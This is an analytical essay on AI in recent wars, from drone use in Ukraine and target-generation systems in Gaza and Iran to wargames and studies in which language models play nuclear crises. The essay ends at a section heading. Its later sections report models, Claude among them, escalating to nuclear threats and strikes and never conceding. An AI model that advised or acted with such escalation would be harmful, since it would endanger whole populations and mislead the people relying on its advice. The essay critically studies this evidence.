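Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but estimates of their share differ by source. Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible* cites a Latvian intelligence estimate of 70 to 80 per cent of the dead and wounded on both sides. Ukraine's own figures for Russian losses vary more, from 96 per cent for March in Dagens' *Ukraine's top commander reveals how they will "break the backbone* (2026) to about 70 per cent for September in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by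 Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

The drop is hard to believe. Drones killed or badly wounded about 33,000 Russians in September and 34,000 in March. For drones' share of losses to fall that far, monthly losses to all other weapons would have had to rise from about 1,400 to 13,500. More likely, officials counted the two months differently. Ukrainian units also have a reason to document drone hits, because verified hits earn them points they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. Drone hits are also easier to document because drones film their own attacks, while a shell that kills a soldier in a wood may leave no record.

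More Ukrainian drone strikes have not brought steadily more Russian casualties. Hodunova (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* that successful strikes on Russian targets of all kinds rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. Yet by late October, no month had exceeded March's number of soldiers killed or wounded by drones. Most of the extra strikes must have hit vehicles, equipment and other drones. Russian troops have also largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones spot them easily.

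A pilot usually picks the target, but on some drones software then takes over for the last few hundred metres. Jammers near the target often cut the pilot's radio link during this final approach, but a drone that has locked on to a vehicle can finish the attack without it. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from between 30 and 50 per cent to around 80 per cent, and that the software can cost as little as $25 a drone. At those rates, the same number of drones would hit 1.6 to 2.7 times as many targets. But Ukraine's crews hit confirmed targets on only about 45 per cent of their missions in April 2026, so either most drones still lack such software or it works less well in ordinary use. Both armies have also dealt with jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in control throughout.

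A few models are more autonomous. Vision of Humanity (2026), a publication of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Russia's Lancet drone can select targets from preset categories. A second Vision of Humanity article reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone recognises 64 kinds of Russian equipment and can attack after losing its signal. It also describes how, in May 2025, seven Russian V2U drones reportedly left their planned mission, circled together and attacked vehicles and civilians. As with the Turkish drone in Libya, outsiders can seldom confirm that nobody was steering the drones.

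### The raid on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force with small drones. Its security service smuggled 117 of them into Russia on trucks and launched them near several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Pilots steered the drones remotely, and AI helped them hit the aircraft at their weakest points. Kirichenko repeats Ukraine's claim to have damaged 34 per cent of Russia's long-range bombers. American officials thought the raid had hit about 20 aircraft, roughly half as many as Ukraine claimed.

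Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on military sites that its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones, which it was already firing at Ukrainian cities.

Russia's restraint is not very surprising. Most of its long-range warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, which the raid did not touch, so its second-strike capability was intact. The bombers had also been launching conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious reason to attack them unrelated to nuclear war. If a nuclear-armed rival made a similar raid on Russian missile submarines in port during a crisis, Russia might interpret it very differently.

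The trucks let small drones reach targets far from the front, which are normally out of their range. But Ukraine said the operation took about 18 months to prepare, and it delivered only 117 drones. Nobody could smuggle in a million drones this way without being noticed.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's military uses a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to propose buildings and other sites to bomb. With such tools, Arab News reports, its analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. If they kept up the higher rate all year, that would be a 730-fold increase:

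(100 × 365) ÷ 50 = 730

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, gave these figures in 2023, but the higher one described an 11-day war in 2021. An army at war collects far more intelligence and assigns more people to analyse it, so software can't account for the whole difference. Kochavi also said that Israel had attacked only about half of the targets.

A second system, Lavender, is more controversial because it proposes people. The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call interviewed six intelligence officers, who said that it had at one point marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was a man, and claimed to have had "zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could approve the entire list in 26 eight-hour days:

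37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

The Israeli military rejects this account. It says it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who might be one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also says analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The rules may require this even if the officers described the practice accurately, since an analyst could spend only 20 seconds on a required check. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would do much to settle the matter, but Israel hasn't published any.

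Israel's campaign has killed tens of thousands of people, and it is unclear how many would have lived if analysts had drawn up the target lists by hand. According to +972's sources, commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, which the military denies. If the sources are right, that rule may have affected the death toll as much as the software did. The software would also have made the rule deadlier, because a longer list gave commanders more occasions to apply it.

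### Maven and the first day in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse images with AI, and it now combines more than 150 sources of data. Its models label objects in satellite pictures, video and radar data, and give each label a confidence score. After officers identify a target, Maven recommends weapons and ranks possible courses of action. A human officer then authorises the strike or passes the file on for further approval.

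Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Vision of Humanity, Claude translated intelligence reports into plain language. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Suggesting targets is a very different job from translating reports, and the public evidence does not establish how much of it Claude did.

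American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 9 April. The air planner David Deptula counted about 150 separate targets on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War. In earlier exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army then set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

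The war did not come close to that pace. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, which would leave just under three minutes to consider each one:

(24 × 60 minutes) ÷ 500 ≈ 2.9 minutes

This calculation assumes that one person reviews every target. If 20 officers divided the targets among them, each would have almost an hour per target. Intelligence staff had also put many of the sites on target lists long before the war. So the number of strikes a day is poor evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the targets.

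Officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry gave more direct evidence to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but that before the attack on Iran, staff did much of that work in several minutes with Maven.

### The school in Minab

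The first day's targets included the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, which two American Tomahawk missiles hit during the school day. Estimates of the dead range from 156, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), to at least 175, the figure a UN education expert gave the Human Rights Council, according to a UN transcript. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. According to most sources, about 120 of the dead were children.

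The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds, citing The New York Times, that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, which is odd if commercial images from a year earlier showed it.

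Staff entered the site into Maven with many others, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies. The personnel who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence may have been relying on a check like this before it existed.

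Former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame the analysts who built the target lists, and think AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams also mattered. He had cut them by about 90 per cent, reducing Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school, though such reviews had become routine.

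UN investigators give a different account of the intelligence, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). They concluded that the United States acted on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it properly, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If they are right, the source of the tip about the commander may matter more than the old database entry. The Pentagon has not released its own findings or said whether AI influenced the choice of the school.

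The wrong entry was years old, so a slower campaign might also have hit the school, but planners with more time would have had a better chance of finding the website. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error." This is the most plausible account of AI's part in Minab, though the unreleased inquiry could change it.

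### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan used drones against each other on a far larger scale than any two nuclear-armed states had before. On 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Both countries launched drones over the next few days. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 at 36 places in a single night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian ones. India also claimed to have hit an air-defence radar at Lahore with a drone. On 10 May both sides attacked air bases and other military sites, India mainly with missiles, and a ceasefire began that afternoon.

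Analysts have read the drone attacks both as an escalation and as a way to avoid escalation. Drones widened the fighting by letting each side attack places far from Kashmir night after night. Drones that test or damage air defences can also look like preparation for a bigger attack. India did then launch a bigger attack, on the air bases, although it might have done so without the drone attacks.

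On the other hand, drones let both governments hit back without risking pilots. In 2019, Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, and the question of his return became a separate crisis. Most of the drones also did little damage, which made the attacks easier for each side to absorb.

The most dangerous steps, the missile strikes on 7 and 10 May, did not depend on drones, and political and military leaders had hours or days to consider them. Senior officers ended the fighting by telephone after American officials pressed both governments. There is no public evidence that automated systems triggered one another, as they would in a flash war. Many of the drones followed set routes or had human pilots, so the conflict was a poor test of whether that could happen.

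### Whether AI has transformed war

Many observers think AI has already raised the pace of killing beyond what people can properly review. The clearest evidence is the account of the officer who had 20 seconds per name, because it describes the review itself, while the figures for Iran mostly describe output. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. CSIS (2025), a research institute in Washington, argues more broadly that war is now changing too quickly to be called steady evolution.

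Others see gradual change. The best-known case is by Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, who argued in 2023 that losses in Ukraine were comparable to those in the world wars, and that armies still survived as they had then, by spreading out, digging in and using cover. Some attacks in Ukraine had succeeded and others had failed with much the same technology, so Biddle concluded that technology could not explain the difference and that how well each side used its forces mattered more.

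Drones have become far more important since Biddle made that argument, but the front has still moved slowly. Latvian intelligence thinks drones make a breakthrough less likely for either side. War Room (2026), a US Army War College journal, argues that small drones have not altered the strategic outcome. Armies also still need people to launch and repair the drones. Opponents find cheap countermeasures too. Kirichenko gives the example of Hezbollah, which used fire-suppression blankets to hide its rocket launchers from Israeli aircraft in 2006. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* points out that Israel's high-tech border defences failed against Hamas on 7 October 2023.

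The war in Iran is evidence for both views. The United States struck targets very fast and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Nearly nine months later his son was leading the country, and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with progress towards victory. In CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, he also said that Israel and Ukraine had used AI targeting earlier, and that its scale was what was new in Iran.

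The two sides could both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. One side is asking how quickly armies choose whom to kill, and the other is asking who wins battles and why. For a global catastrophe, it matters more how many people a war could kill. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* recalls that in 2004 Biddle listed six inventions whose effect on warfare people had overestimated, among them the machine gun, the aeroplane and the atom bomb. Even if Biddle was right that the bomb changed battle less than people expected, it enormously increased the number of people a war could kill.

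By that measure, AI has changed much less so far. The Iran war had killed more than 1,700 civilians by April, according to a human rights group cited by Vision of Humanity. That is a terrible toll, but it is small for a campaign against 13,000 targets, and the threshold for a global catastrophe, a million deaths, is hundreds of times higher. Aiming at particular buildings and vehicles probably killed fewer civilians than older kinds of bombing would have. The same system could kill many more people if commanders chose different targets.

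### What these wars cannot test

None of these wars was between great powers with large autonomous forces. In Gaza and Iran, only one side had advanced AI for choosing targets, so no comparable system could respond to it. Russia and Ukraine are more evenly matched, but their drones mostly fight along a front that has existed for years, and only Russia has nuclear weapons. The swarms that armies use in war contain at most several dozen drones, though China has demonstrated one soldier controlling 200.

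A war between the United States and China could be very different, because both would have many more sensors and long-range missiles and might automate their responses to each other's attacks. Both also have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have when the United States and Israel killed its supreme leader. A nuclear-armed government that feared an equally fast attack on its own leaders might authorize its officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons.

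## Games and experiments with human players

Researchers also ask people to play out hypothetical wars and crises. In a wargame, the organisers give players roles in a crisis, and the players decide what to do next. Some games set two teams against each other. In others, a single team plays against a rival whose moves the organisers wrote in advance.

A game records what the players decided and how they argued about it. War on the Rocks suggests that the arguments matter as much as the decisions, particularly when researchers run a game only once or twice. One game can show that experienced officers might order a strike after a certain provocation, and why, but not how often officers would do so, because another group might choose differently. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than they would be in office.

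Survey experiments question hundreds or thousands of people, so they can measure how often people make a given choice. But each person decides within minutes, with no colleagues to object.

### Machine speed in RAND's game

A game described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) gives some support to the flash war argument. Players commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The usual account of flash war leaves out the danger that a government might deliberately loosen control over its weapons to look determined, just when a mistake would do the most harm.

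RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding a rival's signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. But RAND calls the study exploratory, and these lessons come from a single game. The organisers of any such game also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave. If they assume that the machines respond to force quickly and strongly, that assumption will produce escalation. The game is therefore better evidence that people may fail to foresee their machines' behaviour than that real machines would escalate.

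The think tank CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a game about the uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft that the United States and China plan to deploy in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States should take the lead on rules for avoiding collisions, even if China did not agree to them.

### A lost drone and a lost crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences in response.

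Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams and acted as planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, Katunia, an invented country in a dispute with an American ally, shoots down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and three lost a crewed plane with all four people aboard. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to agree on a plan.

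None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the other teams did. Seven teams are very few, but Lin-Greenberg had assigned the players at random, so one can calculate how easily luck could produce this result. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to strike anyway, they could be any three of the seven. There are 35 such combinations, and only one matches what happened:

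1 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.03

The players' discussions also fit the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of the teams that had lost a crew planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The teams that had lost a drone still wanted to deter further attacks, and their plans included diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. One of them threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again.

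Because the crew always died in these games, the results could reflect only anger about the deaths. Lin-Greenberg checked this with a survey of 158 American officers. They favoured a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot was rescued or captured.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* reports that participants' responses in a 2026 workshop depended on the target, the damage and the deaths, not on whether a weapon used AI.

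In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that restraint after a drone loss may invite more attacks on drones. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. If drones tripled the number of confrontations, the risk of a great war would fall only if each confrontation became less than a third as likely to turn into one. The games can't provide either number. They also involved no AI, since a person on the ground flies a Predator drone. They are evidence of how people react to losing a machine, but they didn't test how an AI would react to an attack.

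### A rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* examines how leaders behave when they don't know how much a rival relies on AI. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security played Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. One randomly chosen group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how good it was or how Purple used it.

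Purple followed a script and escalated regardless of what the players did. It began with a standoff, then launched limited strikes that killed four of Green's military advisers. In the last round it attacked Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how they combined diplomacy, economic pressure and force, or in how severe their first responses were on average. They also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. But in the last round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes. Those who did not struck harder, though still without nuclear weapons. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a heavy strike would end the crisis.

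CSIS takes the similarities as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. The design can't support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing that claim would require another group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS suggests for future games.

The groups were also too small to reveal any but the largest differences. For example, if each group had 14 players and 7 in one group chose a harsh response, at least 13 in the other would have to do the same for the difference to be statistically significant.

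The one significant difference in behaviour could be a fluke, because CSIS compared the groups on at least six measures. If AI knowledge made no difference to any of them, and the six tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant anyway is about one in four:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

However, there was a hint of the same pattern in the first round. Moderately severe moves, which players used to probe Purple's abilities and resolve, made up 60 per cent of choices when Purple's AI was unknown and 36 per cent when it was known. The idea that not knowing a rival's AI leads players to probe more roughly is worth a larger test.

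In their discussions, players who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the systems that helped Purple's leaders decide, to slow the crisis down. Some in the other group worried that cutting Purple's communications would deprive its software of new information and make the software's advice worse. An attack meant to slow the crisis could therefore leave a nuclear-armed rival acting on outdated information about the war.

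### When players hand over control

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, has run games on AI and crises for several years. In a Hoover player briefing (2023), China holds an exercise that looks like an invasion of Taiwan, and the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts from Japan.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a senior Chinese general in a version of the game set in May 2026. Most of the other players were congressional staff and China specialists. A naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and fire on threats. The system had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's team switched it on in a mode that required a human order before it fired. A few days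 later in the game, it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people, and the two countries came close to war.

Every group in the Hoover game chose to require human approval, and none gave it up as the crisis worsened, which is useful evidence of caution. The organisers had scripted the malfunction and the players' loss of control in advance, so the malfunction is not evidence about real weapons. They also assumed that the system could fire even in a mode meant to prevent it, which is a more serious failure than misidentifying a ship.

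Experts in a Taiwan exercise run by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) were wary too. When the organisers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could recommend military action, they immediately asked how it worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room. Real leaders might not have time for such checks.

Players reacted very differently to an older game of Schneider's. Groups have played it 115 times, with players including former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. The players face a possible nuclear attack from an enemy with a cyberweapon that might cut the president's link to the country's nuclear forces. Schneider found that in many of the games, players who feared a complete breakdown of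 command wanted to automate the launch of their nuclear weapons.

CSIS considers it unlikely that any senior leader would hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis. But Schneider's nuclear game suggests that leaders who expect to lose the ability to give orders may prefer a machine's response to no response at all. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared a similar loss of command.

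### How often people follow bad advice

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people approve whatever the machine recommends. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured this tendency in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation might be wrong, and they could change their answer after seeing it.

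People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers trust it more without making them better at judging its advice. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about real specialists.

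In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier images, where a careful person could check the AI's answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the AI trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
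| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row is more relevant to a commander who has just received a false warning. It also adjusts for differences between the groups, including their skill in practice rounds, where the cadets did much better. Even the cadets followed the machine's mistakes about one time in 12. Their training may explain their advantage, but the experiment can't prove this, because people who choose a military academy may already differ from others. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time.

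Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That comparison looks unreliable. The 702 members of the public saw five easy images each, and about four in nine came with AI advice:

702 × 5 × 4 ÷ 9 = 1,560

The analysis covers 1,592 trials, so it seems to include nearly all trials with AI advice, even those where the person and the AI already agreed. If so, someone who gave the right answer at first and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

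Cadets in the experiment changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI (6.5 per cent of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. This casts doubt on the idea that people trust machines much more than they trust each other. The cadets responded more to claims about the adviser's quality, switching 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Relying on such claims is sensible when they are true, but advice can also seem reliable for bad reasons, as the false report about the Chinese ship did.

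### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation might also change how people respond to a nuclear threat. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader could make it more believable by giving a machine the power to launch, so that the leader could not back out at the last minute.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens Britain and other NATO members with a nuclear attack if they come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

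The elected politicians reacted this way as well as the public, which is notable because critics of survey experiments often doubt that ordinary people respond as leaders would. But the respondents had to accept that the system existed and would work as described. A real government would wonder whether Russia was bluffing or had kept a way to switch the system off. It would also have allies to consult, and it might fear that giving in once would invite more threats.

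A more effective threat is not necessarily a safer one. With invented figures, suppose that NATO defies an ordinary threat 60 per cent of the time and that Russia then carries it out 1 per cent of the time. The chance of a nuclear attack is 0.6 per cent:

0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006

Suppose that automation halves the chance of defiance to 30 per cent, but that the machine would launch half the time if NATO defied it. The chance of an attack rises to 15 per cent:

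0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15

In this example, automation makes NATO much more likely to give in, but also makes nuclear war 25 times as likely. The experiment measured only the first effect. A government that paid attention to the experiment might conclude that automated threats work and then start a crisis it would otherwise have avoided.

### Why the results differ

RAND's players escalated by accident, Lin-Greenberg's held back after losing a drone, and knowledge of a rival's AI made little measurable difference to most choices in the CSIS games. Expertise probably doesn't explain much of the variation, because Lin-Greenberg and CSIS both recruited people with professional experience, and the politicians and the public in the British experiment reacted in the same direction. The comparison with the cadets suggests that expertise matters more for judging a machine's advice.

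The scenarios explain more of the difference in results. Lin-Greenberg's teams made one plan in response to one incident, and the game ended before Katunia could reply, so a spiral of retaliation was impossible however aggressive the plan. In the CSIS games, Purple escalated every time, which made a spiral certain. Neither design could show whether two sides that respond to each other would drift into a larger war or de-escalate.

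The kind of technology probably matters most. Lin-Greenberg's drones had human pilots, and the AI in the CSIS games appeared only in a line of an intelligence estimate. In both, people made every decision for Green or America. Machines caused trouble in the RAND and Hoover games, where they could act before anyone stopped them. These findings are compatible, since people may be fairly careful with the decisions they get to make while the danger comes from events that happen before they can decide. But the evidence that the danger comes from such events is much weaker, because in a game the machine does whatever an umpire or a script requires. No one has yet published a game in which real military software commanded both sides' weapons.

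Most of these players were also American. Chinese or Russian officers might have different views about when to obey a machine or how to answer the loss of a drone, and CSIS says future games should include more people from other countries. Researchers have also started to use language models as players, partly because models can repeat a game far more often than officials can. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

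Researchers need to repeat a game many times because even a large effect is hard to detect in a few games. If crises escalated to a major war 10 per cent of the time without autonomous weapons and 30 per cent with them, researchers would need to run about 62 games of each kind, or 124 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Of these games, only Schneider's nuclear game, with 115 sessions, comes close to that number.

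## Crises played by language models

A language model's choices in a simulated crisis are mainly evidence about the model. Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that such games reveal little about how people would fight a nuclear war. The games are still relevant to the likelihood of war because armed forces already use language models and may come to ask them for advice in a crisis.

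### The first studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulation games in which language models controlled eight invented nations. In each game, one model played all eight for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

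All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated to some degree. The nations the models played tended to arm against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Their policy brief on the experiment, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that the most escalatory and erratic model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Nearly all commercial chatbots have had it, so the most escalatory model was also the least typical.

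Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* gave 21 teams of experts and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same crisis near Taiwan. Players first set the rules for using a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 13 about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often, meaning that the differences were not statistically significant. With 21 human teams, a fairly large difference could go unnoticed. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second.

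Other results suggest that these models were poor substitutes for people. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the players rarely argued. Telling it that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their choices.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which used newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

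The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, each with a score they could not see. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, and all-out conventional war 100. The nuclear actions began at 125, with an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population 1,000.

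Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often it got at least as far as each level:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Tactical nuclear use (450) | Threat to cities (850) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

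The models threatened far more than they carried out. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in a scenario where each player was told that the other was about to strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

GPT-5.2's two cases came from a rule that Payne added to imitate accidents. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or more, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities. Both choices were extreme but fell short of all-out war, which some of the paper's footnotes still describe as GPT-5.2's choice. Payne's rule only escalated, whereas real accidents can also weaken a response, for example when a missile fails to launch. *Strategic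 nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne's charts mix them with the moves the models chose.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in about 650 moves, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times. Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. After a move at any nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated about a quarter of the time.

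Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is the scoring. Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would therefore lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Threats against cities had their full value only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so the rules also rewarded using one. The scoring did not count civilian deaths. The models did not know the scores, but they could see the territory changing hands.

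### What the 95 per cent means

Many headlines resembled Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for nuclear signalling, which is much milder. Payne's paper contains both claims. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent. Payne also told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models routinely used battlefield nuclear weapons.

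The figure is a sound measure of nuclear signalling but a less certain measure of nuclear use. Threats against cities score 850 or 950, so a count of everything scored 450 or higher may include games in which a model only made threats. It may also include moves that the accident rule raised to 450 or higher. Most of the games probably included a nuclear strike, but the exact share is unclear.

The headlines also make it easy to confuse the share of games with the share of decisions. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 9 per cent chance of reaching 450, about 95 per cent of games would get there:

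1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95

According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model reached 450 in at most 11 per cent of its moves. The models were therefore less aggressive than the headlines imply, though in a real crisis a single strike could be catastrophic.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

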